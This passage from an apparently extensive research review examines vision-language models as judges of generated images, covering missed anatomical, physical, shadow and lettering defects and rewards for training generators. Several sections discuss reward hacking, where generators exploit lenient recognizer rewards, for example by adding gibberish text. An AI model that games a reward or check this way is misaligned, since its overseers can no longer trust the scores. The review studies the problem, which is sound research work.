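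The largest labeled set so far is Achilles-600K. In *Diagnose-to-Generate*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) used its 585,000 training images to train ARGUS, a detector that names each defect and draws a box around it. Training rewarded ARGUS for naming a defect only if its boxes overlapped the human annotators' boxes enough. Without this rule, its F1 fell only from 0.83 to 0.79, but the average overlap fell from 0.75 to 0.43. A detector can therefore learn to flag the right images without learning where the defects are, much as Gemini 3.1 Pro did in SalArt-VQA.

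The comparison with other judges is less reliable. ARGUS's overlap of 0.75 is far above Gemini 3.1 Pro's 0.28, but the precision figures can't be right. Gemini's precision would require about 770 false flags, when the test contains only 198 clean images. ARGUS was trained on the output of four generators, and Li and colleagues say this variety doesn't show that it will work on others.

Test sets often have too few clean images. *ImageDoctor* (2025) describes a judge that marks suspected flaws on a heatmap. One of its tests uses 955 images from RichHF-18K, only 69 of which have no marked artifacts. Older localization tools are even worse at recognizing clean images. Zhang and colleagues adapted three of them to choose among the boxes in SalArt-VQA. The best, LEGION, chose correctly for fewer than half of the defective images, and none of the three could answer that an image had no defect.

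A detector with many false alarms may still be useful for training an image generator. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds one such detector, ArtifactReward, to the generator's rewards.

### Defects that a lower threshold won't reveal

Reluctance to report a defect can't explain why models miscount. A model can answer "How many fingers does this hand have?" without saying that anything is wrong, and "six" is as easy to answer as "five". Yet when Vo and colleagues asked models about animals with an added leg, 94% of the wrong answers gave the normal number of legs.

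The same thing happens with real bodies. *6 Fingers, 1 Kidney* (2025) tested VLMs on medical images of people with unusual anatomy. For patients with more than five fingers on a hand, the models answered "five" in 74% of cases. For patients whose kidneys had fused into one, they reported two separate kidneys in 96% of cases. In one model family, increasing the size from 2 billion to 235 billion parameters raised accuracy on unusual anatomy only from 25.0% to 25.9%. Mentioning in the prompt that the anatomy might be rare improved accuracy modestly.

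Both explanations are right, but for different failures. Models like GPT-5.4 and GPT-4o report almost no defects largely because their threshold for reporting one is too high, and better instructions can fix that with little effort. But a model that mistakes a six-fingered hand for a normal one will miss the defect at any reasonable threshold, and lowering the threshold further mostly adds false alarms. Different models also miss different defects. At least one of the 20 models in SalArt-VQA answered all four questions correctly for 69% of the defective images, compared with 53% for the best single model. The 69% is an upper limit for combining the models, since a real system wouldn't know which one was right.

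*Evaluating the Evaluators* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, September 2026) gives a further sign that judges report what a picture ought to contain. The benchmark tested 23 VLMs on pictures from 22 generators, without showing the VLMs the prompts. Each question had one answer based on what the image showed and another based on what the prompt intended. Where the two differed, accuracy was about 10 points lower, and 89% of the wrong answers matched the intention. The models presumably inferred the intention from the rest of the picture. As Zhao and colleagues note, the mismatched images may also be harder for other reasons.

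On the benchmark's questions about generation artifacts, where guessing gets 28%, Gemini 3 Pro scored 66%, GPT-5.2 scored 65% and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 52%. The best of five human experts scored 68%. Several small open models did better than all of them, led by MiniCPM-V 4.5 with 77%. Gemini 3 Pro was still the best model on the benchmark as a whole, so general ability with images is evidently a poor guide to which model finds defects best. These models are about a year old, and those in SalArt-VQA date from early 2026 or before, so today's leading models may do better.

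Training on labeled examples helped here too, raising the open model Ovis2.5-9B from 75% to 82%, the highest score on these questions. The training and test questions came from the same collection, so the gain may not carry over to images from new generators.

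## Errors of content, physics and cause

An image without malformed hands or melted objects can still show the wrong object, put it in the wrong place, or leave an ice cube frozen in a hot pan. *Seeing Isn't Believing* (Khan, Suryanarayanan et al., 2026) tests whether judges notice such errors by planting them in correct images. Its benchmark, FOCUS, also comes close to testing a generator against its paired judge, because Google's Gemini models both made the errors and judged them.

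### Planted errors

Khan and colleagues took 750 prompts from seven existing benchmarks and used Gemini 3 Pro Image to generate a picture for each. Given each prompt and picture, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote an instruction for an edit that would introduce a particular kind of error, such as a shadow pointing toward the light. Gemini 3 Pro Image then made the edits. People compared the edited pictures with the originals and kept 1,844 that contained a real but subtle error, along with 519 harmless edits, which changed the picture without making it a worse answer to the prompt.

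Four VLMs judged the results: Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Qwen3.5-397B. In single-image scoring, the judge rated the original and the edited picture separately, and it missed the error if the score stayed the same. In pairwise comparison, it was shown both pictures and missed the error unless it picked the original. In a third format, it scored the edited picture with the original as a reference, and missed the error if it gave full marks. Some versions required one overall verdict, and others required separate verdicts on aspects such as accuracy, completeness and image quality.

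The table gives percentages for five of the nine versions. A good judge should treat the two pictures as equal when the edit is harmless, so higher numbers are better in the last two columns.

| Format | Errors missed, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Errors missed, other judges | Harmless edits treated as equal, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Harmless edits treated as equal, other judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One image, overall score | 46.2 | 53.1–54.8 | 54.7 | 62.7–68.3 |
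| One image, separate aspects | 33.0 | 34.0–46.5 | 43.3 | 43.0–60.2 |
| Two images, overall choice | 31.5 | 31.8–36.1 | 27.1 | 20.3–35.1 |
| Two images, separate aspects | 17.7 | 23.6–25.9 | 14.2 | 11.4–19.0 |
| One image with a reference | 21.7 | 27.8–30.0 | 30.4 | 33.0–35.9 |

Across all versions of single-image scoring, Gemini 3.1 Pro missed 32% to 46% of the planted errors, and the other judges missed up to 56%. Gemini 3.1 Pro could propose an error and Gemini 3 Pro Image could draw it, but Gemini 3.1 Pro often gave the resulting image the same score as the correct one.

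This doesn't show that a paired judge is worse than an outside one. Gemini 3.1 Pro missed fewer errors than the other three judges in most formats. But the generator made these errors because it was instructed to. When a generator makes a mistake on its own, the cause may be a false belief that its paired judge shares, and FOCUS can't detect that.

The miss rates also don't apply to ordinary generated images, because the people checking the edits threw out obvious errors along with edits that hadn't worked. There is no human score to compare them with either. The checkers saw the two pictures side by side with a description of the intended error, which is much easier than finding the error in a single picture.

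### Scoring one image or comparing two

In single-image scoring, asking for separate aspect scores instead of one overall score hardly improved the judges' ability to tell planted errors from harmless edits. It cut Gemini 3.1 Pro's misses from 46% to 33%, but it also made the scores less stable. The the share of planted errors that changed the rating rose from 54% to 67%, and the share of harmless edits that did so rose from 45% to 57%. The gap stayed at about ten points, and it hardly grew for the other judges. A judge that gives several scores has more chances to change one of them, and the test counts an error as missed only if every relevant score stays the same.

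The true difference is probably larger than ten points, because the test counts increases in a score as well as decreases. A planted error should mostly lower scores, while harmless edits could move them either way. Even so, a drop in a single score from one of these judges is weaker evidence of an error than the miss rates alone suggest.

Pairwise comparison had the lowest miss rates, but random guessing can lower them. A judge that notices no errors and never changes its score misses every error in single-image scoring, but it may miss only half in pairwise comparison if it picks winners at random. This could explain some of the drop from 46% to 32% for overall verdicts. Khan and colleagues ran each comparison in both orders, which stops a judge from gaining by always choosing the first image but doesn't remove the effect of random choices.

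Pairwise comparison can lead judges to pick a winner between equally good images. Gemini 3.1 Pro treated a harmless edit and its original as equal only 27% of the time when it made an overall choice, and 14% of the time when it compared separate aspects. This matters little to someone who needs one good image, but it can lead someone comparing two generators to see a difference where there is none. A comparison also can't show that both images are bad.

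The reference format has a similar weakness. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave full marks to 22% of the pictures with errors and only 30% of the harmless edits, so it mostly took marks off for differences from the reference. When Khan and colleagues replaced the reference with a different correct image, the share of pictures with errors that got full marks fell to 16% for Gemini and from 28% to 17% for Qwen. They suggest that judges benefit from a correct reference that looks different, but the judges may instead have found more differences to penalize.

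### Which errors judges miss, and whether reasoning helps

Khan and colleagues sorted the errors into four groups: wrong objects and attributes, incoherent scenes, physical implausibility, and faulty lettering. Physical implausibility was the hardest group in both single-image scoring and pairwise comparison. It includes broken laws of physics, effects that don't follow from their causes, materials that don't change when they should, objects used in absurd ways, and figures of speech depicted literally. Incoherent scenes, such as a photorealistic person in a flat cartoon, were the easiest to catch.

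More reasoning didn't reliably help. The main results used the highest reasoning setting, and the researchers then repeated the best single-image and pairwise versions at lower settings. The medium setting missed the fewest errors in single images, and low or medium usually did better than high on pairs. The main results may therefore slightly understate what these judges can do. It is unclear why the highest setting often did worse, because the developers don't reveal the models' full reasoning.

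Judges also sometimes named an error without lowering the score. Khan and colleagues had another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read Gemini 3.1 Pro's written explanations and look for any mention of a mistake. It found some mentions of errors that the scores didn't reflect, more often in single-image scoring than in comparisons. However, counting these as detections improved the results only slightly, so the judge never mentioned most of the missed errors.

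Newer models show a similar pattern on much easier questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants. The top five models got 96% to 98% right on a single try, but their average fell to 86% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and all the variants. Visual perception questions accounted for 73% of wrong answers across the benchmark, and extra reasoning helped far less with them than with questions about text and symbols.

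The 73% depends partly on how many of the questions are visual, and the researchers chose only starting questions that at least one of five models from the first half of 2026 had gotten wrong. Google's *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* notes that leading models improved significantly on the test over the next six months. The results still matter for judges, because checking one image can require many small observations of this kind.

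The top five models got every group right at least once in several tries, so their errors were intermittent. Asking a judge for several verdicts on an image should remove many such errors, though not those it repeats every time. The test also covers little physics, since only 16 of its questions concern common sense and physical reasoning.

### Shadows that point the wrong way

*Where Did the Light Come From?* (Morita, Kitada and colleagues, 2026) isolates one kind of physical error, incorrect shadows. Its test, ShadowBench, uses 458 real scenes, each photographed with and without some object. The researchers used these photographs to make three versions of each scene: one with the object and its true shadow, one with the object but no shadow, and one with the object and shadow mirrored. The mirrored shadow usually conflicts with the light in the rest of the scene.

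The models had to identify which way a visible shadow points, work out where a missing shadow would fall, and judge whether a shadow fits the scene. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, averaged so that always giving the same answer doesn't raise a model's score.

| Task | Guessing | GPT-5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read a visible shadow (left, down or right) | 33.3 | 81.7 | 88.6 | 93.2 |
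| Infer a missing shadow (left, down or right) | 33.3 | 46.4 | 50.8 | 85.7 |
| Say whether one image's shadow is consistent | 50.0 | 52.7 | 52.4 | 92.6 |
| Choose the correct image of two | 50.0 | 54.1 | 63.0 | 90.9 |

Both models could interpret shadows but were close to guessing when they judged a single image. They had opposite biases, with GPT-5 calling 92% of the images consistent and Gemini 3.1 Pro calling 77% inconsistent, and both could barely tell consistent images from inconsistent ones. Based on the published figures, GPT-5 accepted about 95% of the correct shadows and 89% of the wrong ones. If 70% of a generator's shadows were correct, keeping only those GPT-5 accepted would raise that share to 71%.

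Gemini 3.1 Pro showed some ability on the two-image test, which removes the bias toward yes or no. The 19 open models averaged 51%, but they reached 80% when the choice was between the correct shadow and no shadow. Judges like these could therefore teach a generator to add shadows but not to point them in the right direction.

Mirroring an object also reverses the shading on it, so the test may not isolate the shadow. Morita and colleagues checked this by having an image editor redraw only the shadow in a new direction. On the 98 edited images without visible flaws, the open models scored 52%, about the same as before. Asking the models to reason step by step didn't help.

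Image generators did better than the judges on shadow direction. The researchers gave image editors the scene without the shadow and asked them to add one, without specifying a direction. The same VLM, Gemma 4 31B, then reported which way each new shadow pointed. By this measure, FLUX.1 Kontext was right 80% of the time, Gemini 3 Pro Image 79%, GPT Image 2 73% and OmniGen2 61%. When the judges had to infer the direction themselves, Gemma 4 31B scored 42% and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 51%.

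This is unusually good evidence against the assumption that judging is easier. Both kinds of model worked on the same scenes with the same three possible answers, so their percentages are comparable. If anything, the method underrates the editors, because Gemma sometimes misreads their shadows. People who looked at FLUX.1 Kontext's shadows found the right direction in 86% of scenes, about as often as people who inferred the direction themselves.

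But the result covers only one physical relation. The editors also started with a real photograph, in which the lighting was already consistent. A generator that starts from a prompt has to create the lighting along with everything else, and may do worse.

Morita and colleagues then had an image editor, FLUX.1 Kontext, make a reference image for the judges. It added a shadow to the version with the object but no shadow, and the VLM chose whichever of the two test images better matched the result. The open models' average rose from 51% to 74%, and Gemma 4 31B went from 50% to 90%, nearly the human score. A wrong drawing misled a model in the maze tests described earlier, but here the drawings were right often enough to help. This method may work less well for checking the generator's own images, since a generator that misplaced a shadow the first time could misplace it again in the reference.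 ShadowBench avoids this problem by making the wrong shadows without a generator.

### Physics in video

Video gives a judge more evidence than a still image because it shows both a cause and its effect. In *Physion-Eval*, Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2026) took 2,486 real videos of physical events, such as pouring and cutting. They gave the first frame and a caption of each to video generators, including Sora 2 and Veo 3.1, which generated the rest. People found at least one visible physical error in 83% of the generated videos that showed the action from outside, and in 94% of those that showed it from the point of view of the person acting.

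Gemini 3.0 Pro, now about a year old, missed 74% of the flawed videos in the first group and 90% in the second, even though untrained viewers easily saw the errors. Even if it accepted every flawless video, keeping only the videos it accepted would raise the flawless share only from about 17% to 21% in the first group, and from about 6.5% to 7% in the second. Generating and judging these videos are both hard for the models.

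Part of the problem is again the judge's threshold, since VLMs seem to treat footage as real unless the prompt suggests otherwise. *PhyDetEx* (2025) tested VLMs on possible and impossible videos with three prompts, which either didn't mention AI generation, said the videos might be AI-generated, or said that they were. As the warning got stronger, the models caught more of the impossible events but also rejected more of the plausible videos.

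Some of these tests are easier than they look. PhyDetEx used videos from the Impossible Videos benchmark, and *TRAVL* (2025) reports that models can exploit the wording of that benchmark's multiple-choice physics questions without seeing any video. Four of the five options describe something implausible, and the questions hint that one of those is right. *TRAVL* therefore built its own test from pairs of plausible and implausible videos, so that a model has to watch the video to answer.

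As with the five-legged animals, the model may contain the necessary information but not use it. *PhysicsLENS* (2026) cites a study, GeoPhys, in which VLM judges detected physical violations in video at close to chance. A score computed directly from the output of an image encoder, with no extra training, did better.

### Training judges to find physical errors

Training on human verdicts can improve a judge. *RoboJudge* (2026) found that leading VLMs agreed poorly with people about physical interactions in generated videos of robots. A 9-billion-parameter model trained for this task agreed with people more than any other judge tested.

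A model trained to judge images may learn rendering shortcuts instead of physical constraints. Esfahani, Salem and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision Models Learn Physical Constraints or Rendering Shortcuts?*, used 3D rendering software to make 5,500 images from 500 scenes. Each scene has one correct version and ten with a deliberate violation, such as a floating object, a missing reflection or a wrong shadow. The software records each change, so nobody has to label the images by hand.

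Without training, the small VLM LLaVA-1.5-7B labeled nearly every image as wrong, and its balanced accuracy was 49.5%, about the 50% expected from guessing. After training on 300 of the scenes, it reached 93% on new scenes of the same kind. Its average F1 for telling correct images from violations was 95%, close to the human score of 96%. It was worse at naming the violation, with an average F1 of 64%, compared with 82% for people.

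Esfahani and colleagues then tested the model on the same violations made by a method it had not seen in training. For example, the software can produce a wrong shadow either by changing the light or by pasting in a shadow from another rendering, and the model had seen only one of these in training. Its F1 fell from 64% to 41% for naming the violation and from 95% to 78% for detecting one. When the researchers kept the method and changed the objects, materials and lighting, the scores fell less, to 52% for naming and 87% for detecting. The model had apparently learned to recognize traces of how the software made the violations, as well as some physics.

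This result suggests a risk in training on any planted errors, including those in FOCUS. A judge could learn to spot the marks that editing leaves, which a generator's own errors wouldn't have. The researchers report this comparison only for LLaVA-1.5, an old and small model, and larger models may learn more of the physics.

### Working out what should have happened

To check an image against a prompt for a red car, a judge only has to find the car and look at its color. A physical error is harder to detect because the right answer is in neither the prompt nor the image. The judge has to see what is there, work out what would be there if the scene obeyed the laws of physics, and compare the two.

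The ShadowBench results suggest that the main weakness is inferring what a missing shadow should look like. Gemini 3.1 Pro correctly read visible shadows 89% of the time but inferred missing ones only 51% of the time. The open models also compared images well once FLUX.1 Kontext had drawn the expected shadow.

Other tests suggest that this step causes many errors, but not most of them. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) sorted 8,573 wrong answers from 24 models on intuitive visual reasoning tasks. It attributes 53% to misperceiving what the picture shows and 41% to failing to infer what it doesn't show, such as earlier events or hidden objects. Only 5% were failures of logic. This may be why extra reasoning helps so little, since a model can't reason to the right answer if it has misread the picture or has no expectation about what isn't shown.

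Some impossible scenes don't require this step. A sofa floating in a living room is very rare in photographs, so a judge could flag it just for being unusual. *Can Vision-Language Models Truly Understand Images?* (2026) argues that models can detect some anomalies from statistics about which things appear together. In its tests, models were moderately good at recognizing physically impossible scenes, and better at recognizing things that were out of context. A wrong shadow gives no such clue, because a shadow falling to the left is common in photographs and is wrong only when the other shadows in the scene fall to the right.

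Errors of cause and effect can be even harder to see. A picture of an unbroken glass on a stone floor is wrong only if the prompt says that the glass has just fallen from a balcony. To catch the error, the judge has to infer that the glass would have shattered, but it must still report what the picture shows rather than what it expects. If it made the same mistake as the models that counted four legs on five-legged dogs, it would report broken glass.

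One remedy is to work out the expectation separately and give it to the judge as a question. In *OmniPhys* (2026), a language model uses a database of physical facts to write specific questions about what an image should show. A VLM that judged 200 FLUX.1-dev images this way agreed with the majority of three people with physics training on 80% of them. This is encouraging, but agreement can be high by chance if most of the images are right or most are wrong. The three people also agreed with one another only moderately to substantially, so some of the VLM's disagreements with the majority may not be errors.

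## Misspelled and malformed text in images

Text should be easier to check than physics because the prompt usually gives the exact spelling. If a user asks for a café sign that says COFFEE, the judge only has to read the sign and compare six letters. The sign can be misspelled, with well-formed letters that are wrong or out of order, or malformed, with a letter that is missing a stroke or runs into its neighbor. Models often miss both kinds of error because they read the intended word instead of the letters actually drawn.

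### Reading and proofreading

Developers train text recognizers to work out what writing says despite odd fonts, dirt and blur, so a recognizer should read a scratched STOP sign as STOP. Proofreading requires noticing the deviations that recognizers are trained to ignore. *TextPecker* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways recognizers fail at proofreading. They read a broken letter as the correct one, and they skip lettering that is too blurred or distorted to read with confidence.

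A model can read text accurately and still be very poor at spotting errors in it. On generated images, the open VLM Qwen3-VL-8B read 94% of the well-formed Chinese text correctly, but its F1 for detecting malformed characters was only 0.02, even though the prompt told it to mark them.

VLMs also correct misspellings. In *When Semantics Mislead Vision* (2025), Liu, Shu and colleagues changed a MOTEL sign to MMOTEL and a PULL sign to PULLa, but the models still read MOTEL and PULL. On a larger test with many incomplete words and rare strings, GPT-4o scored an F1 of 45 out of 100, while people scored 97. Some of those pictures were hard to read for other reasons, such as low contrast. *When VLMs Trust Context* (2026) used clear images instead, including 151 in which a look-alike had replaced a letter, such as an "e" for a "c". On those 151, the models gave the printed text 53% of the time and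 the conventional word 42% of the time.

A model that corrects misspelled text in an image can choose the wrong word. *Visual Merit or Linguistic Crutch?* (2026) reports that the recognition model DeepSeek-OCR read "ayreadl" as "already", but read "eepetadr", a scrambled "repeated", as "expected".

Accuracy on clean text is a poor predictor of this behavior. In *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash and the small model Qwen3.5-4B both misread 0.35% of the words in clean documents. Scrambling about 5% of the characters also caused errors in the unaltered words, and the factor by which the error rate on those words increased was more than five times as large for one model as for the other. *When Low CER is Not Enough* (2026), which tested models on historical documents from Uruguay, found that a VLM may also be inconsistent within a document, correcting some spelling errors and leaving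 others. The conventional recognizer DocTR didn't seem to correct spelling, though it did make reading errors.

Asking directly for misspellings helps somewhat. Liang and Zhang (2025), in *Vision Language Models Are Not (Yet) Spelling Correctors*, collected photographs with real spelling mistakes and told models to check every word. GPT-4o flagged 48% of the faulty images, and 99% of its flags were right. Claude Sonnet 4, which like GPT-4o is now an old model, flagged 68%, but only 70% of its flags were right.

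This bias affects a judge much as the bias toward four-legged dogs does. Suppose a judge reads correct signs perfectly but reads 42% of misspelled signs as the conventional word, the rate in the test with look-alike letters. If 70% of a generator's signs are correct, keeping only those the judge accepts raises that share to 85%. But if the user wants a brand name that looks like a misspelling, the same judge will reject about 47% of the correct signs.

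### Rewards based on a text recognizer

Several developers have used text recognizers to train image generators. *TextRefine* (2026) lists Seedream 2.0 and 3.0, X-Omni and BLIP3o-NEXT among the generators trained this way. The usual reward is:

reward = 1 − d/ℓ

Here ℓ is the length of the requested text, and d is the edit distance, the smallest number of letters one must insert, delete or replace to turn the recognized text into the requested text. Suppose the requested text is COFFEE. If the sign is drawn as COFFE and the recognizer reads it correctly, d is 1 and the reward is 1 − 1/6, or 0.83. But if the sign is drawn as COFFEE with one malformed letter, and the recognizer still returns COFFEE, d is 0 and the reward is 1. A perfectly drawn sign gets the same reward, so training doesn't favor it over the malformed one.

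The version of this reward released with Flow-GRPO, a widely used reinforcement learning method for image generators, is even more lenient. According to *What Does RL Post-Training Teach Text-to-Image Models?* (2026), it ignores capitalization and spaces, and it sets d to 0 if the requested text appears anywhere in the recognizer's output. If the prompt asks for a sign that reads "COFFEE", one that reads "COFFEE COFEE OFFCE" therefore gets the maximum reward.

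If the recognizer skips a blurred word that the user requested, the reward falls, as it should. But if it skips a line of illegible lettering that nobody requested, the reward stays too high.

The reward can also be too coarse. Chinese characters consist of smaller components, but a recognizer gets each character either right or wrong. *Decompose Radicals, Then Reward* (Xie, Ye and Chen, 2026) points out that a generator may get no credit for fixing one of two broken components. In the paper's example, a specialized recognizer misread a malformed character and gave it no credit, while a multimodal model inferred the character from the surrounding words and gave it full credit.

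### TextPecker

Zhu and colleagues trained a judge to transcribe images, replacing each malformed character with a marker. They collected text-heavy images from eight generators. A recognizer drafted the transcripts, and people corrected them and marked the defects.

Chinese has thousands of characters, each of which can be malformed in many ways, so the researchers also made artificial errors. Their software deletes a character's strokes, swaps their positions or adds strokes from other characters. Together the two sources supplied about 1.4 million training samples, including correct text. The artificial errors mattered most for Chinese. Training without them lowered the share of well-formed Chinese text that Qwen3-VL-8B read correctly from 95% to 84%, while training with them raised it to 97%.

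TextPecker's reward has two equally weighted parts. One is a structural score, 1 − 5m/n with a minimum of 0, where m of the image's n characters are malformed. The word COFFEE with one malformed letter scores 1 − 5/6, or about 0.17. The factor of 5 makes rare defects in long texts matter more, so one malformed letter in a hundred lowers the score by 0.05 instead of 0.01. However, every image with at least 20% malformed characters scores 0, so the structural score can't rank those images by how bad their lettering is.

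The other part measures how well the text matches the request. It pairs each requested word with the most similar word in the image, regardless of order, and counts every missing or extra word as a full error. If the marker counts as one wrong letter, the damaged COFFEE scores 0.83 on this part. Its total reward is then 0.5, compared with 1 from the recognizer. A perfect COFFEE with one extra gibberish word would score 0.5 on this part, so adding gibberish now lowers the generator's reward.

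The table shows F1 for noticing malformed characters in whole images.

| Model | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.17 | 0.23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.11 | 0.06 |
| InternVL3-8B | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| InternVL3-8B after training | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B after training | 0.86 | 0.93 |

Training greatly improved the models without changing their design, so a lack of suitable training data explains the low scores better than any limit in how VLMs process images.

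The low scores understate how well the models can spot a flawed image, however. A model gets credit only if the number of characters it marks is within about 30% of the true number, regardless of where the marks are. If an image has three malformed letters and GPT-5 marks one, the test counts this as a failure, even though one mark is enough to reject the image. The high scores somewhat overstate the trained models' ability, because those models were trained on images from the same generators. On images from Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, which supplied no training images, TextPecker's F1 was 0.75 for ordinary lettering and 0.57 for extremely stylized lettering.

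### Training with a flawed reward

Zhu and colleagues found that a recognizer's reward worked well for training generators to render English text, even though the recognizer repairs broken letters. They trained generators with either the recognizer's reward or TextPecker's, then scored the results with TextPecker. The text match score ranges from 0 to 1.

| Generator and language | Malformed characters: before / recognizer reward / TextPecker reward | Text match: before / recognizer reward / TextPecker reward |
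|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev, English | 32.8% / 2.4% / 1.2% | 0.34 / 0.60 / 0.72 |
| Qwen-Image, English | 3.6% / 1.1% / 0.8% | 0.73 / 0.83 / 0.84 |
| Qwen-Image, Chinese | 6.7% / 4.7% / 2.7% | 0.81 / 0.87 / 0.90 |

For FLUX, the recognizer's reward raised structural quality, the share of characters without a defect, from 0.67 to 0.98. TextPecker's reward added only about 0.01, though that was half of the remaining defects. FLUX probably improved so much because its lettering was so bad that the recognizer couldn't read it, so more legible letters earned a higher reward. The recognizer's tendency to read malformed letters as correct ones matters much only when most letters are legible.

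The flawed reward worked less well for Chinese, removing only 30% of Qwen-Image's malformed characters, compared with about 70% in English. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) offer a likely reason in *TextVerifier*. A wrong letter in English changes the word the recognizer reads, but the recognizer usually still reads a Chinese character with a missing stroke as the intended one.

TextPecker's larger advantage for FLUX was in matching the requested text, where the score rose from 0.60 to 0.72. About a third of this gain came from pairing words more sensibly, which doesn't require noticing defects. The advantage also depends on the training procedure. With a stronger procedure that also rewarded attractive images, it shrank to 0.02 for FLUX but grew from 0.01 to 0.07 for Qwen-Image in English.

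The average reward can also be high when many images still contain errors. *What Does RL Post-Training Teach Text-to-Image Models?* reports that training with the recognizer's reward raised the average reward from 0.54 to 0.92 on 200 new prompts. But the recognizer could read back the exact text in only 64% of the images, up from 19%, so more than a third still had errors that the recognizer itself could detect.

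Because TextPecker both supplied the reward and scored the images, some of its advantage could be reward hacking. An outside test suggests that most of the advantage is real, at least for Chinese. Chen and colleagues trained Qwen-Image with different rewards and scored the results with their own judge, TextVerifier. It accepted 81.2% of the characters before training, 82.2% after training with a recognition reward, and 91.9% after training with TextPecker. Training with TextVerifier itself reached 91.5%, slightly less than with TextPecker, even though TextVerifier was also the judge.

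The recognition reward did much worse here than in Zhu and colleagues' experiment. The training texts and the scorer were different, but the recognizer may also have contributed. Chen and colleagues used the newer PP-OCRv6, which was over 99% confident in a clearly malformed character. Recognizers may become less useful for scoring damaged text if they keep getting better at reading it.

Ordinary VLMs can supply a useful reward too. *TextAlign* (Cui, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used Qwen3.5-9B, without training it for the task, to check each image for eight defects, such as misshapen characters, missing words and replaced letters. The reward is the share of the eight defects that the VLM doesn't find. COFFEE with one malformed letter would get 7/8 if the VLM noticed the defect and 1 if it didn't. Training the generators FLUX.1-dev and Z-Image-Turbo with this reward improved their spelling,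 according to a separate recognizer. People also preferred the trained generators' text to that of the originals, which is better evidence, since a recognizer may miss the remaining defects. So a VLM's reward can improve a generator's spelling even if the VLM isn't good at finding errors, just as Janus-Pro improved by training on its own unreliable verdicts.

### Image models and judges in late 2026

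The best generators now score very high on the usual tests of lettering. *Nemotron-Labs-VisualCreation* (2026) reports that SenseNova-U1.5 scored 98.8 out of 100 on LongText-Bench, which tests long passages, and 94.8 on CVTG-2K, which tests several pieces of text in one scene. However, text recognizers score both benchmarks, so images with malformed letters can still score well.

Other tests find more problems. *WeGenBench* (2026) used TextPecker to compare the characters in each image with the requested ones. GPT-Image-2 drew 85% of the requested characters, but only 52% of the characters it drew were requested. Some of the extra text may be reasonable, since a real shop window has more than one sign, but the paper attributes a similar result for Nano Banana 2 to invented text and typographical errors. *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* (2026) shows an image in which a rival model, Seedream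 5.0 Lite, left out "DAILY" and garbled the opening hours as "12-8M".

The clearest test of recent judges is Chen and colleagues' benchmark of 7,358 Chinese characters from 308 generated images. Human annotators found errors in 642, so 91.3% were correct. The judges saw one cropped character at a time. The VLMs were also told which character to expect and to count missing, extra, broken or misplaced strokes as errors. The published counts give the following results.

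| Judge | Recall | Specificity | d′ | Correct among accepted characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.8% | 99.2% | 0.8 | 91.7% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 12.1% | 99.0% | 1.2 | 92.2% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 54.0% | 83.3% | 1.1 | 95.0% |
| PP-OCRv6, flagging confidence below 0.9 | 34.7% | 97.9% | 1.6 | 94.0% |
| TextPecker | 76.5% | 92.1% | 2.1 | 97.6% |
| TextVerifier | 85.8% | 98.3% | 3.2 | 98.6% |

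GPT-5.6 Sol missed 94% of the malformed characters and would have given slightly more correct verdicts by accepting every character. Gemini 3.7 Flash caught far more errors, but mainly because it flagged far more characters. The images contain about 24 characters each, so if false alarms were independent, Gemini would flag at least one character in about 99% of flawless images of that length, and even TextVerifier would do so in about a third. The recognizer's confidence separated good characters from bad ones better than any of the three general VLMs did, as measured by d′.

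These VLMs didn't have to work out what to look for or where, so the search problem from the section on anatomical defects can't explain their low scores. GPT-5.6 Sol's low recall is partly due to a high threshold, but because its d′ is also low, lowering the threshold would mostly add false alarms. *Cognitive Mismatch in Multimodal Large Language Models for Discrete Symbol Understanding* (Li, Kuang and colleagues, 2026) reports similar failures with malformed handwritten characters, which models often replaced with the nearest valid character.

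TextVerifier does much better with only 0.36 billion parameters. It compares the picture of a character with a description of the character's components and their arrangement. For part of its training, Chen and colleagues had an early and a late version of an image-repair model redraw the same character in the same place. The late version usually drew it better, so the pairs provided examples of generators' mistakes without anyone having to label them. The same researchers built both TextVerifier and the benchmark, and they report no score for human readers under the same conditions as the judges. But the result is consistent with TextPecker's, where training also turned a VLM that detected almost no errors into a good judge.

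Chinese is probably the hardest case for judges, and GPT-5.6 Sol may do much better with English letters. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the leading models in TextPecker's English test, are more than a year old. Lettering was also a weak point for judges in more general tests from 2026. In *Search Beyond What Can Be Taught* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash's scores for 500 images correlated at 0.87 with people's, but agreement was weaker for prompts where the exact shapes of the letters mattered. *ImagenWorld* (2026) found that a VLM judge agreed with people on how well an image fits its prompt about as well as people agreed with one another, but the judge was too lenient about visible defects such as unreadable text.

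## Judging with a model's own probabilities

The judges in the previous sections answered a question, picked an image or gave a score. Another approach uses the probabilities that a model computes anyway, without asking it for a verdict. A generator has to learn which images go with which captions, so it may already be able to judge whether an image and a caption match.

### Why a generator should be able to judge

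A text-to-image generator gives each image x a probability P(x | c) that depends on the caption c. Bayes' rule turns this into the probability of a caption given an image:

P(c | x) = P(x | c) P(c) / P(x)

Here P(c) is the probability of the caption before anyone sees the image, and P(x) is the image's probability averaged over all captions. Suppose a picture shows a red cube on a blue ball, and the generator is 20 times as likely to draw it for "a red cube on a blue ball" as for "a blue cube on a red ball". If the two captions were equally likely beforehand, the first now has a probability of 20/21, or about 95%. P(x) is the same for both captions, so it doesn't affect their ranking.

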